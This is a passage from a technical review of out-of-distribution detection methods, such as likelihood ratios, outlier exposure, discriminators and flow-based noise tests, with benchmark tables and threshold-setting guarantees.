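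Under the entropic account, a ratio should therefore remove one source of error but may still order inputs incorrectly. This fits Kim and Yoon's mixed results. When the main model was trained on digits and the ratio scored 8.7%, the model had apparently saved more bits on clothes than on digits.

Kim and Yoon tried to correct the entropy directly. They first added Gaussian noise only to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on faces, AUROC approached 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. This confirms that noise lowers the likelihood, but that effect would follow from every explanation above.

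A real detector doesn't know which inputs are OOD. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, therefore adds noise to every input and sets its strength by the input's similarity to the training data:

1. A ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet computes features for the test image and for all training images.
2. SPEM finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between the test image and any training image.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, with $\alpha=0.4$.
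4. The flow computes the likelihood of the noisy image, and SPEM flags the image if this is low.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an image with a similarity of 0.60 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. SPEM scored at least 92% on all ten pairs, including 99.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Most of this success comes from the pretrained network. The similarity $\lambda$ alone scored 99.5% on that pair and roughly matched or beat SPEM on all ten pairs. A variant that discarded the image and gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength scored 99.4%. The flow in that variant does little more than measure the strength of the noise.

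Kim and Yoon acknowledge that SPEM does not beat similarity alone in these tests. To show that the flow can contribute, they replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that separate the two groups only moderately. With SVHN as the task, SPEM scored between 78% and 82%, compared with 76% for the random numbers alone. But the flow's plain likelihood scores above 99% on the same pairs, so adding the random numbers destroyed most of the information in that likelihood.

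Their theorems have a related limit because they concern average likelihoods over whole distributions, and these averages alone do not determine how often a detector ranks two individual inputs correctly.

The entropic and background explanations are mostly compatible, since images with large plain areas also tend to have low entropy. Neither rules out estimation error, which can make the model assign too high a probability to simple outliers. Even without settling the question, a designer can use the equation for the ratio to compare how many bits the main model saves over the background model on task data and on each kind of validation outlier.

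### A better density model need not detect better

Li and colleagues looked for signs that better generative models gradually reduce the problem, as they should if estimation error were easy to train away, but found none.

Their simplest example is one-dimensional, and the in-distribution data, the OOD data and the model all follow normal distributions with variance 1. The in-distribution mean is 0, the OOD mean is 2, and the model's mean is adjustable. A model with mean 0 matches the in-distribution data exactly, and its likelihood detects outliers with an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity makes it useless as a description of the data but raises AUROC to 92.1%, because it then ranks larger values as more likely to be outliers. The exact model scores lower because it also flags very negative inputs, which are almost never outliers here.

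They found the same conflict in real models:

- They described the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. The model's likelihood on ImageNet test data fell at every step, and its detection of new classes improved at every step.
- They trained flows of several sizes on faces and tested them against CIFAR-10. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on faces detected poorly, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the likelihood improved.
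- They used the training loss of a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet, as the score. It worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals but failed on textures. The generator could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately although it had never trained on them.

Li and colleagues conclude that likelihood is the wrong quantity because detection also depends on how probable the input is under the OOD distribution. In the one-dimensional example, the log-ratio of the two true densities is $2-2x$, which ranks inputs by the value of $x$ and reaches 92.1% with two accurate models. This supports ratios in principle, but it assumes that the denominator describes the outliers, which a model of mutated training data may not do.

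Their results also affect model selection. Bits per dimension on held-out task data is a reasonable measure of a generator, but a designer cannot use it to tell which of two good models will detect outliers better. Estimation error may still be the cause, since the tiny amount of misplaced probability in the house-number example would not show up in that measure either.

In another of their examples, half the training data is dogs, split equally among 1,000 breeds, and half is cats, split equally among ten. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives any one dog breed a hundredth of the probability of any one cat breed, so dogs look much more unusual than cats. A detector meant to flag other animals should ignore breed, but choosing what to ignore again requires some idea of the outliers.

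### Testing the noise instead of the likelihood

Bomatter and colleagues use neither likelihoods nor background models. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a continuous normalising flow, which learns a reversible path from random noise to images. Running the flow backwards on a familiar image should give ordinary noise, which for a 32 × 32 colour image means 3,072 values that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

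SITN tests this with two statistics. The Anderson-Darling statistic sorts the values and compares them with the normal curve, so it detects a wrong average, spread or shape. The second statistic looks for patterns among neighbouring values. It splits the noise into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean:

$$S_{\text{CV}}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{PSD}}}{\mu_{\text{PSD}}}$$

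Pure noise has roughly equal power at all frequencies, apart from random variation, so its value is about 1. A sequence alternating between +1 and −1 would have all its power at one frequency and a value of about 55.

SITN converts each statistic into a quantile, the share of held-out in-distribution images with a lower value. The score is the larger of the two quantiles, so an image needs to fail only one test. The AUROCs were:

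| In-distribution | OOD | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 67.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% | 98.6% |

SITN did best on every pair but one, where all three scores were above 99%. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the face photographs to the size of the CIFAR-10 images, because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images would have blurred them and made detection trivial. They cite another detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 99.9% to 50.2% after the same change.

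The comparison does not include Ren and colleagues' ratio, and none of the pairs is near OOD. SITN also responds strongly to covariate shift. Its AUROC was 97% on JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 photographs, so it would flag many images that a classifier may still handle correctly.

Large plain backgrounds also cause errors. The flow fails to turn them into ordinary noise even when the images are in-distribution, so the Anderson-Darling statistic wrongly flags those images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect the U-Net architecture is the cause. SITN does not share the likelihood's bias toward simple images, but plain backgrounds can bias it in the opposite direction.

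Li and colleagues' objection to typicality also applies to SITN, which measures two properties of the noise and will miss an outlier whose noise is normal in both. The method's theory guarantees only that OOD inputs as a group produce the wrong distribution of noise, so a single OOD input can still produce noise that looks ordinary.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test a whole batch of inputs at once. Their generative model is a probabilistic circuit, a network of simple distributions that can compute the probability of any part of an input exactly. The test averages these partial probabilities over the batch and measures how far the averages are from those the circuit predicts. They report better detection than with the overall likelihood or typicality on tabular data and handwritten digits. The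 test can warn that a system's inputs have changed, but it cannot decide which individual inputs to reject.

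## What both methods estimate and when each applies

Outlier exposure retrains a classifier, while the likelihood-ratio method compares two generative models. But both compare the task data with a second dataset that represents the outliers. With unlimited data and perfect training, their scores would depend on the same quantity.

### The best test when the outliers are known

Suppose a designer knew both the density of the task data, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the density of the outliers, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, shows that the best detector flags $x$ when

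$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>\tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. Among all detectors that wrongly flag the same share of task inputs, none catches more outliers. This holds at every threshold, so no other score has a higher AUROC.

For example, suppose two kinds of input each make up 5% of the task data. The first kind makes up 75% of the outliers and the second 5%, while the remaining outliers look like common task inputs. A detector allowed to wrongly flag at most 5% of task inputs can flag only one of the two kinds. The ratio of outlier frequency to task frequency is 15 for the first kind and 1 for the second, so the detector should flag the first, which catches 75% of the outliers. A model of the task data assigns both kinds the same likelihood, so likelihood alone can't determine which to flag.

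In practice $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown, so a detector has to use a substitute. The simplest is a constant, which makes the ratio proportional to $1/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the best test is then to flag inputs with a low likelihood. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) credit Christopher Bishop's 1993 paper on novelty detection with showing that uniform outliers reduce the optimal decision to a threshold on the density. They add that the density then also gives the best possible AUROC. But nearly every image drawn uniformly from pixel space is static noise, which few detectors need to catch.

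### A discriminator ranks inputs as the ratio does

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a designer can estimate the ratio without a generative model. A binary discriminator trained to separate task data from auxiliary outliers ideally outputs

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}=\frac{1}{1+\lambda\,r(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{out}}$ is now the density of the auxiliary outliers and $\lambda$ is their weight relative to the task data. An input with $r=0.25$ gets 0.80 when $\lambda=1$ and 0.44 when $\lambda=5$. An input with $r=1$ gets 0.50 and 0.17. The weight changes the values but not the order, so the discriminator has the same AUROC as the ratio.

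A likelihood ratio with a mutation-based background model ideally ranks inputs in the same order as a discriminator between original and mutated inputs. For plain likelihood, the equivalent discriminator separates task data from uniform noise. A network can separate photographs from noise without learning how they differ from other photographs, which helps explain why likelihood is poor at detecting out-of-distribution images.

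Real models can differ greatly from this ideal. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared both pairs on CIFAR-10, with these AUROCs:

| Score | SVHN | Classrooms | Faces | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ likelihood | 7.1% | 89.0% | 57.8% | 53.0% | 57.1% |
| Discriminator against uniform noise | 71.2% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| PixelCNN++ likelihood ratio | 12.6% | 88.9% | 58.3% | 53.6% | 59.7% |
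| Discriminator against mutated images | 55.1% | 66.1% | 48.5% | 47.1% | 52.9% |

The average leaves out uniform noise, which all four detected perfectly. On real images, the theoretically equivalent scores differ because neither training set contains anything like a house number or a classroom, so the networks must extrapolate. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the discriminator because it is easier to train, but their results show only that both approaches work badly on these images. On DNA, Ren and colleagues' ratio scored 12 points higher than a discriminator trained on the same two kinds of data.

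The likelihood ratio's 12.6% on house numbers is also a failed replication, since Ren and colleagues had reported about 93%. Bitterwolf and colleagues used Ren and colleagues' code with a 10% mutation rate and a weight-decay coefficient of 10. In the table, the ratio's results are almost identical to those of plain likelihood, as they would be if the background model had learned almost nothing. Kim and Yoon's much higher AUROC on the same pair shows that the correction can work, but a designer should check that the ratio ranks inputs differently from the likelihood.

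### What outlier exposure estimates

For an input $x$, the target in the outlier exposure loss is a class label if $x$ is task data and the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes if it is an auxiliary outlier. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an average target of

$$t_k(x)=p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{in})+\frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

for class $k$, where $p(k\mid x,\text{in})$ is the probability of that class if $x$ is task data. The expected loss at $x$ is proportional to the cross-entropy $-\sum_k t_k\log f_k(x)$, which is smallest when the classifier's output $f$ equals $t$. The optimal output is therefore $t$, and its maximum softmax probability is

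$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\Big[\max_k p(k\mid x,\text{in})-\frac{1}{K}\Big]+\frac{1}{K}$$

This score combines the discriminator's estimate with the classifier's confidence above chance. In an ideal network with a reject class, one minus the reject probability equals $p(\text{in}\mid x)$, and the largest known-class probability equals $p(\text{in}\mid x)\max_k p(k\mid x,\text{in})$.

The three scores can disagree about which of two inputs is more familiar. Here is an example with two classes, where higher values mean more familiar:

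| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Largest class probability, given task data | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Reject-class product | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Outlier exposure score | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The discriminator and the product both score A as more familiar than B, while outlier exposure scores B as more familiar. With two classes, chance is 0.50, so A's class probability of 0.60 is 0.10 above chance, compared with 0.35 for B. The outlier exposure ranking depends on the number of classes. With the same probabilities and ten classes, A and B both score 0.55. With 100 classes, A scores higher, at 0.541 compared with 0.514 for B.

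The loss weight $\lambda$ also affects the ranking. If the values in the table were computed with $\lambda=1$, raising $\lambda$ lowers $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ for B faster than for A, and above $\lambda=9$ outlier exposure would rank A above B too. In a plain discriminator, $\lambda$ never changes the ranking.

The energy margin loss leads back to the discriminator. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that its optimal energy is

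$$E(x)=m_{\text{out}}-p(\text{in}\mid x)\,(m_{\text{out}}-m_{\text{in}})$$

With margins of −23 and −5, A has an energy of −21.2 and B has an energy of −15.8, so A looks more familiar. The class probabilities stay the same as an ordinary classifier's.

### When class confidence helps and when it hurts

If the test outliers are the same kind as the auxiliary outliers, $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ is the best possible score and adding class confidence can only introduce errors. Class confidence helps when the two kinds differ. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with house numbers as the only auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10. The discriminator detected house numbers perfectly but had an average AUROC of 58.5% on the other test sets. Multiplying its output by the class confidence of a classifier trained in the same network raised the average to 90.2%.

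The opposite case can occur with one-euro coins, which have a common design on one side and a national design on the other. Suppose a classifier has to name the issuing country, and the auxiliary outliers are poker chips. For the common side, the correct output is a uniform distribution over the countries, which is also the outlier exposure target for a poker chip. An ideally trained classifier gives identical outputs for both, so no score computed from those outputs can separate them.

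A discriminator easily separates the coin from the chip, since both sides of the coin are task data. The reject-class product also separates them easily, because it is close to zero for the chip and about $1/K$ for the coin. When a task includes many inputs that contain no information about the class, a reject class, a discriminator or the energy margin loss is therefore a better choice than ordinary outlier exposure.

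### The methods under identical training

To compare the scores fairly, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods with the same Wide ResNet design and the same auxiliary outliers, about nine million OpenImages photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They trained most networks from scratch for 100 epochs, but for the energy method they fine-tuned an ordinary classifier for ten.

In the shared version, a single network has $K+1$ outputs: $K$ for the classes and one for the discriminator. Each loss acts on its own outputs, so the two tasks influence each other only through the layers they share. These are the FPR95 values, with in-distribution inputs as the positives:

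| Training and score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.6% | 65.6% | 35.9% | 92.8% |
| Reject class, $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ | 18.8% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
| Reject class, product | 16.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 84.5% |
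| Shared discriminator, $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ | 19.6% | 77.5% | 31.9% | 95.3% |
| Shared discriminator, product | 16.0% | 58.8% | 33.0% | 82.7% |

The methods that use outliers had similar averages over five combinations of task and auxiliary data. Outlier exposure and the reject-class and shared-discriminator scores in the table averaged between 18.4% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary classifier.

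The near-OOD columns show a clearer pattern, which matches the implied scores. The three methods that estimate only $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ did worse than an ordinary classifier on both near-OOD tests. The methods that also use class confidence did better than these three, but still did worse than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

The likely reason is that both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, while OpenImages does not. A discriminator can learn to recognise the source and so accept images from either CIFAR dataset. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images for the auxiliary outliers instead, the shared discriminator's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 77.5% to 24.7%, although this run also used simpler image augmentation. They also report that shrinking the two groups of images with different interpolation methods let the discriminator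 reach 100% training accuracy without learning to detect any other outliers.

Sharing a network between the classifier and discriminator improved detection. With the same OOD score, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 21.4% when the two were separate and 16.1% when they shared a network. On CIFAR-100, sharing reduced it from 41.9% to 33.1%. Classification accuracy also rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Most of this gain came from the discriminator. Combining the original, separately trained classifier with the discriminator from the shared network gave 16.0% and 33.4%. A designer can therefore leave a deployed classifier unchanged and train a second, shared network only to detect outliers, although running both networks takes more computation.

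A discriminator can also learn from unlabelled task data, which the classification loss in outlier exposure cannot use. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. Outlier exposure on the labelled tenth had an FPR95 of 86.4% and a classification accuracy of 72.5%. Shared training on all the images gave an FPR95 of 28.4% for the discriminator and a classification accuracy of 86.7%.

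When the outliers are unknown, they recommend the product score, with either a reject class or a shared discriminator. They leave open whether the outlier exposure score is ever fundamentally better than the product.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Likelihood has another problem that a ratio avoids. A density measures probability per unit of volume, so it changes when a designer describes the same inputs on a different scale. If $z=f(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates, then

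$$p_Z(f(x))=p_X(x)\,\Big|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big|^{-1}$$

Suppose the task data lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, and the background density is 1 everywhere in that range:

| | At $x=0.1$ | At $x=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Task density, measured in $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Task density, measured in $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Task density, measured in $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |
| Task density divided by background density, in all three | 0.2 | 1.8 |

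Changing the scale from $x$ to $x^4$ changes which input looks more unusual, from the one at 0.1 to the one at 0.9. The likelihood ratio at either input stays the same because the change of scale multiplies both densities there by the same factor.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that an invertible change of description loses no information, so with unlimited data it should not change which inputs a detector flags. They prove that, under mild conditions, some invertible change can give the inputs almost any ranking by density. Even if the data must have the same distribution before and after the change, such as a standard Gaussian, a suitable change in two or more dimensions can still swap the densities of any two points. Typicality has the same problem because it also depends on the density.

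They illustrate this with an artificial image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The near-black colours occupy 1,000 times the volume of the white ones, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. A person would call the white pixels anomalies, but a perfect density model rates them as no more unusual than the near-black ones.

Le Lan and Dinh's proof applies to continuous data. An invertible relabelling of DNA letters or of the 256 possible pixel values does not change any probability, so coordinates alone cannot explain why PixelCNN++ assigns higher probability to house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh point out that choices such as how to divide a text into tokens can cause similar problems. Their result shows that density does not guarantee anomaly detection, but it does not show that pixel values are a particularly bad description. A likelihood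 ratio does not depend on the coordinates, but it needs a background distribution, which they describe as an explicit guess about the anomalies.

Järve and colleagues tested whether likelihood works better in other coordinates. They trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier instead of on pixels, then compared its likelihood with six existing scores computed from the same classifier. The AUROCs were:

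| Task | Likelihood, near OOD | Best existing score, near OOD | Likelihood, far OOD | Best existing score, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 90.6% | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 81.1% | 79.4% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.2% | 83.7% | 63.8% | 93.9% |

For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, likelihood reached 93.3%, so the reversal disappeared. The class labels used to train the features help explain this result. On ImageNet-200, likelihood did little better than guessing on near OOD. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features scored higher, with AUROCs of 70.9% on near OOD and 77.2% on far OOD. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for this task.

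They also suggest that outlier exposure uses their result about uniform outliers, but that seems to confuse two meanings of "uniform". Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for outliers, which does not make the outliers evenly distributed over the input space.

### Learning the ratio for each pixel

Some recent detectors use auxiliary outliers to learn the likelihood ratio directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) does this for driving scenes, where a segmentation model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car. Outlier exposure can make such a model flag rare known classes, such as bicycles, as unknown, because low confidence can result from either a rare class or an unknown object.

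Their method leaves the segmentation model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its features:

1. Cut an object of an unknown class from another dataset and paste it into a driving image.
2. Run the segmentation model and take the feature vector it computes for each pixel.
3. Train the small classifier to separate the pasted object's pixels from all the others.
4. For a new image, convert the classifier's outlier probability $p$ for each pixel into the ratio $p/(1-p)$.

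A probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. An ordinary classifier would often give overconfident ratios for features unlike those in its training data. Hölle and colleagues therefore make the network output two positive numbers, $e_{\text{out}}$ and $e_{\text{in}}$, as the amounts of evidence for each answer, and compute

$$p=\frac{e_{\text{out}}+1}{e_{\text{out}}+e_{\text{in}}+2}$$

If the evidence is 8 for an outlier and close to 0 for task data, $p$ is 0.9 and the ratio is 9. If the evidence for an outlier is only 0.5 and the evidence for task data is still close to 0, $p$ is 0.6 and the ratio is 1.5. The ratio stays near 1 when there is little evidence for either. An added loss term penalises evidence for the wrong answer.

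Hölle and colleagues report an average false positive rate of 2.5% over five benchmarks, the lowest among the methods they compared, and an average precision of 90.91%. Their method leaves the segmentation unchanged and adds negligible computation. The ratio is still based on pasted objects, so the detector's performance depends on how closely those objects resemble real road obstacles.

### No score is best for every kind of outlier

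The Neyman-Pearson ratio contains $p_{\text{out}}$, so the best score depends on the outlier distribution. In Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example, flagging large values is optimal because the outliers have a mean of 2. If their mean were −2, the AUROC of the same score would fall from 92.1% to 7.9%. Flagging values with low in-distribution density gets 85.5% in both cases, so it is a reasonable choice when the outliers could be on either side, but it is never the best one when their side is known.

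More task data cannot solve this problem, because task data contain no information about where the outliers are. Järve and colleagues cite a proof by Fang and colleagues (2022) that no method can learn to detect all kinds of outliers perfectly from in-distribution data alone. Le Lan and Dinh cite a related result that no test can guarantee doing better than chance without some assumption about the outliers.

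Despite these results, detection can work because a designer usually knows something about the likely outliers. The designer can supply that knowledge as examples, by training on auxiliary outliers, or as an assumption about which patterns matter, by using a mutation-based background model. The choice depends on which assumption is easier to justify for the data.

### Choosing a method

Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give a rough idea of what labels and outliers are each worth. These are average AUROCs on the same seven test sets:

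| | No auxiliary outliers | Auxiliary outliers |
|---|---|---|
| No class labels | 63.4% (likelihood ratio) | 89.0% (discriminator) |
| Class labels | 91.9% (MSP) | 97.3% (outlier exposure) |

The likelihood ratio would still average only 74.9% if Ren and colleagues' result for house numbers replaced the failed replication. Against CIFAR-100, the nearest of the seven sets, the discriminator scored 58.6%, MSP 89.6% and outlier exposure 90.0%. For near OOD, the labels therefore improved detection far more than the outliers did.

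Outlier exposure is clearly better than the likelihood ratio for small labelled images when a suitable outlier collection exists. The likelihood ratio is more useful for unlabelled sequences, especially when both of its models already exist. On large or fine-grained image tasks, outlier exposure often performed worse than scores that need no outliers, so a designer should start with the original classifier.

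| Labels | Available outliers | Data | Method to try first | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Large, varied collection | Small images or short texts | Outlier exposure, or a reject class with the product score | Fine-tuning or one training run; one pass per input |
| All | Large, varied collection | Many task inputs that reveal nothing about their class | Reject class with the product score | One training run; one pass per input |
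| Some | Large, varied collection | Images | Discriminator and classifier in a shared network | One longer training run; one pass per input |
| None | Large, varied collection | Images | Discriminator; expect weak near-OOD detection | One training run; one pass per input |
| All | None, or a poor match | Large or fine-grained image tasks | Distance score on the existing classifier's features | No retraining; statistics from the training data |
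| Pixel labels | Objects to paste into scenes | Driving scenes with a fixed segmentation model | Small ratio classifier on the model's features | Training a small network; little extra computation |
| None | None | DNA or similar sequences | Likelihood ratio with a mutated background | Two generative models; tuning; two likelihoods per input |
| None | None | Text, with a fine-tuned language model and its parent | Likelihood ratio against the parent | No training; two likelihoods per input |
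| None | None | Images | Likelihood ratio, tested against plain likelihood | Two generative models; tuning; two likelihoods per input |

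## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

To turn a score into a detector, its designer has to tune it and set a threshold. If information about the test outliers leaks into either step, the detector will perform better in testing than in use.

### Tuning without the test outliers

Task data alone cannot settle the outlier weight $\lambda$ in outlier exposure or the mutation rate $\mu$ in the likelihood ratio. A designer therefore needs validation outliers, separate from both the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers. The two original papers chose theirs differently:

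| Task data | Validation outliers | Main test outliers | What tuning can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sets of Hendrycks and colleagues | Noise and corrupted training images | Noise, textures, scenes, other classes | Sharp photographs of new classes |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST letters | Handwritten digits | New kinds of clothing |
| CIFAR-10, likelihood ratio | Grey-scale CIFAR-10 | House numbers | New objects in full colour |
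| Ten bacterial genera | Genera discovered from 2011 | Genera discovered later | DNA that is not bacterial |

The validation outliers that Hendrycks and colleagues made also included geometric means of two images, speckle noise, and images with shifted or inverted colour channels. Making them requires no extra data and reveals little about the test photographs, but the uniform noise used in tuning does resemble the Gaussian noise in the tests.

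The corrupted images all have damaged detail, layout or colour, so a detector that reacts only to such damage would pass this validation but miss a sharp photograph of an unknown animal. An inverted photograph of a ship still shows a ship, so tuning on it also rewards a detector for flagging a known class.

Ren and colleagues used real datasets as validation outliers where they could, and tuned the competing methods on the same outliers as their own. The validation letters resemble the test digits, since both are symbols on a plain background, but neither resembles a new kind of garment. The grey-scale validation photographs all show known classes, so a detector can succeed on them just by detecting the missing colour.

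The bacteria are the best choice of the four, because the validation genera are new in the same way as the test genera and no genus is in both. The bacterial data still contain no DNA from the patient's own cells. If the classes have dates, a designer can copy this split by training on the oldest classes, tuning on later ones and testing on the newest.

### Keeping auxiliary and test outliers apart

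*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) applies a stricter rule to outliers used in training. Its benchmark covers 158 time-series datasets, such as heart recordings and movement data. Each dataset serves in turn as the task data, and the others supply the outliers. Datasets with the same type of signal as the task data are near OOD, and all others are far OOD.

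When the test outliers are near OOD, the auxiliary outliers come only from the far group, and vice versa. Otherwise, a detector could learn to recognise the datasets used to test it. Lunardi and colleagues state that the original form of outlier exposure permits such overlap, but Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly require the auxiliary and test sets to be disjoint. The new near/far rule is stricter because it separates kinds of outlier as well as individual examples.

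Outlier exposure did badly under this rule. With in-distribution inputs as the positives, its FPR95 on near OOD was 72.6% for single-channel series and 76.1% for multichannel series, compared with 67.0% and 62.5% for MSP after ordinary training.

The choice of score may explain much of this. Lunardi and colleagues scored the exposed classifier only with MSP, which also performed poorly with their own method, HyperTF. When HyperTF was trained with auxiliary outliers and tested on near-OOD series with several channels, its FPR95 was 84.6% with MSP and 4.9% with a Mahalanobis score. Without auxiliary outliers, the FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score was 6.1%, so the outliers contributed little.

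### A threshold from in-distribution data

A designer cannot set a threshold that catches 95% of the outliers before seeing them, but can control the false-alarm rate using in-distribution data alone:

1. Set aside $n$ in-distribution inputs that play no part in training or tuning.
2. Compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $a$ and calculate $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-a)\rceil$.
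4. Flag a new input if its score is above the $k$-th score in the list.

If a new in-distribution input comes from the same source as the $n$ held-out inputs, its score is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ possible ranks. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most $a$. With 999 held-out inputs and $a=5\%$, the threshold is the 950th score.

This guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets. The actual false-alarm rate varies around 5% from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for sets of 999 inputs and about 2.2 points for sets of 99.

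In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) set a threshold this way for recordings of brain activity. They aimed for 1% false alarms and got 1.5% on the test recordings. A likely reason is that they divided the recordings into two-second segments, and segments from one person resemble each other. Thousands of segments from a few people therefore give little information about how a new patient will score, so a designer should count patients when judging whether the held-out set is large enough.

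The threshold does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of outliers. In the same study, the detector caught about 99.5% of segments with the wrong sampling rate. For segments with a slightly stronger high-pass filter, which removes slow signals, its AUROC was only 60.4%, so it probably misses most of them at the same threshold. The false-alarm guarantee also stops holding when the task data change, for instance after a hospital buys new equipment.

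### A guarantee on the share of outliers caught

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to guarantee a catch rate. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a small error. The method needs a clean in-distribution sample and an unlabelled sample that mixes in-distribution inputs with outliers.

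Let $\pi$ be the share of outliers in the mixture and $F(t)$ the share of a group that scores at or below $t$. The mixture's scores are a weighted average of the two groups' scores, so

$$F_{\text{out}}(t)=\frac{F_{\text{mix}}(t)-(1-\pi)F_{\text{in}}(t)}{\pi}$$

Suppose 10% of the mixture are outliers, and a threshold lies above 80% of the clean scores and 73% of the mixed scores. Then $F_{\text{out}}=(0.73-0.9\times0.80)/0.1=0.10$, so we can calculate, without labeling any outliers, that the threshold misses 10% of them.

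The division by $\pi$ also magnifies sampling error. If the share of mixed scores below the threshold is wrong by one percentage point, the estimated miss rate is wrong by ten. To keep the error in the miss rate below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, each sample must contain more than

$$n=\frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

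inputs. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, that is about 315,000 inputs per sample when 10% of the mixture are outliers, and about 35 million when 1% are.

The designer must also know $\pi$ or an upper limit on it. Underestimating $\pi$ can break the guarantee. Overestimating it is safe as long as outliers tend to score higher than task data, because a higher estimate lowers the threshold, so the detector catches more outliers but also raises more false alarms.

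The guarantee covers only outliers like those in the mixture, and it does not limit false alarms. If the score cannot distinguish outliers from normal inputs, the method can catch 95% of outliers only by flagging about 95% of all inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore describe the theory as depending on a suitably powerful anomaly detector.

### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common outliers are. If a detector catches a share $c$ of the outliers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the in-distribution inputs, the share of real alarms is

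$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)f}$$

With $c=95\%$, the CIFAR-10 false-alarm rates that Hendrycks and colleagues reported after outlier exposure, 9.5% on average and 28.0% against CIFAR-100, give:

| Frequency of outliers | Real alarms, average test set | Real alarms, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One for every five in-distribution inputs | 67% | 40% |
| One in 100 inputs | 9% | 3% |
| One in 1,000 inputs | 1% | 0.3% |

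The top row uses the ratio from the paper's tests. If one image in 1,000 is an outlier, a stream of 100,000 contains 100 outliers. The detector catches 95 of them and raises about 9,490 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real at that frequency, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, a hundredth of the average rate.

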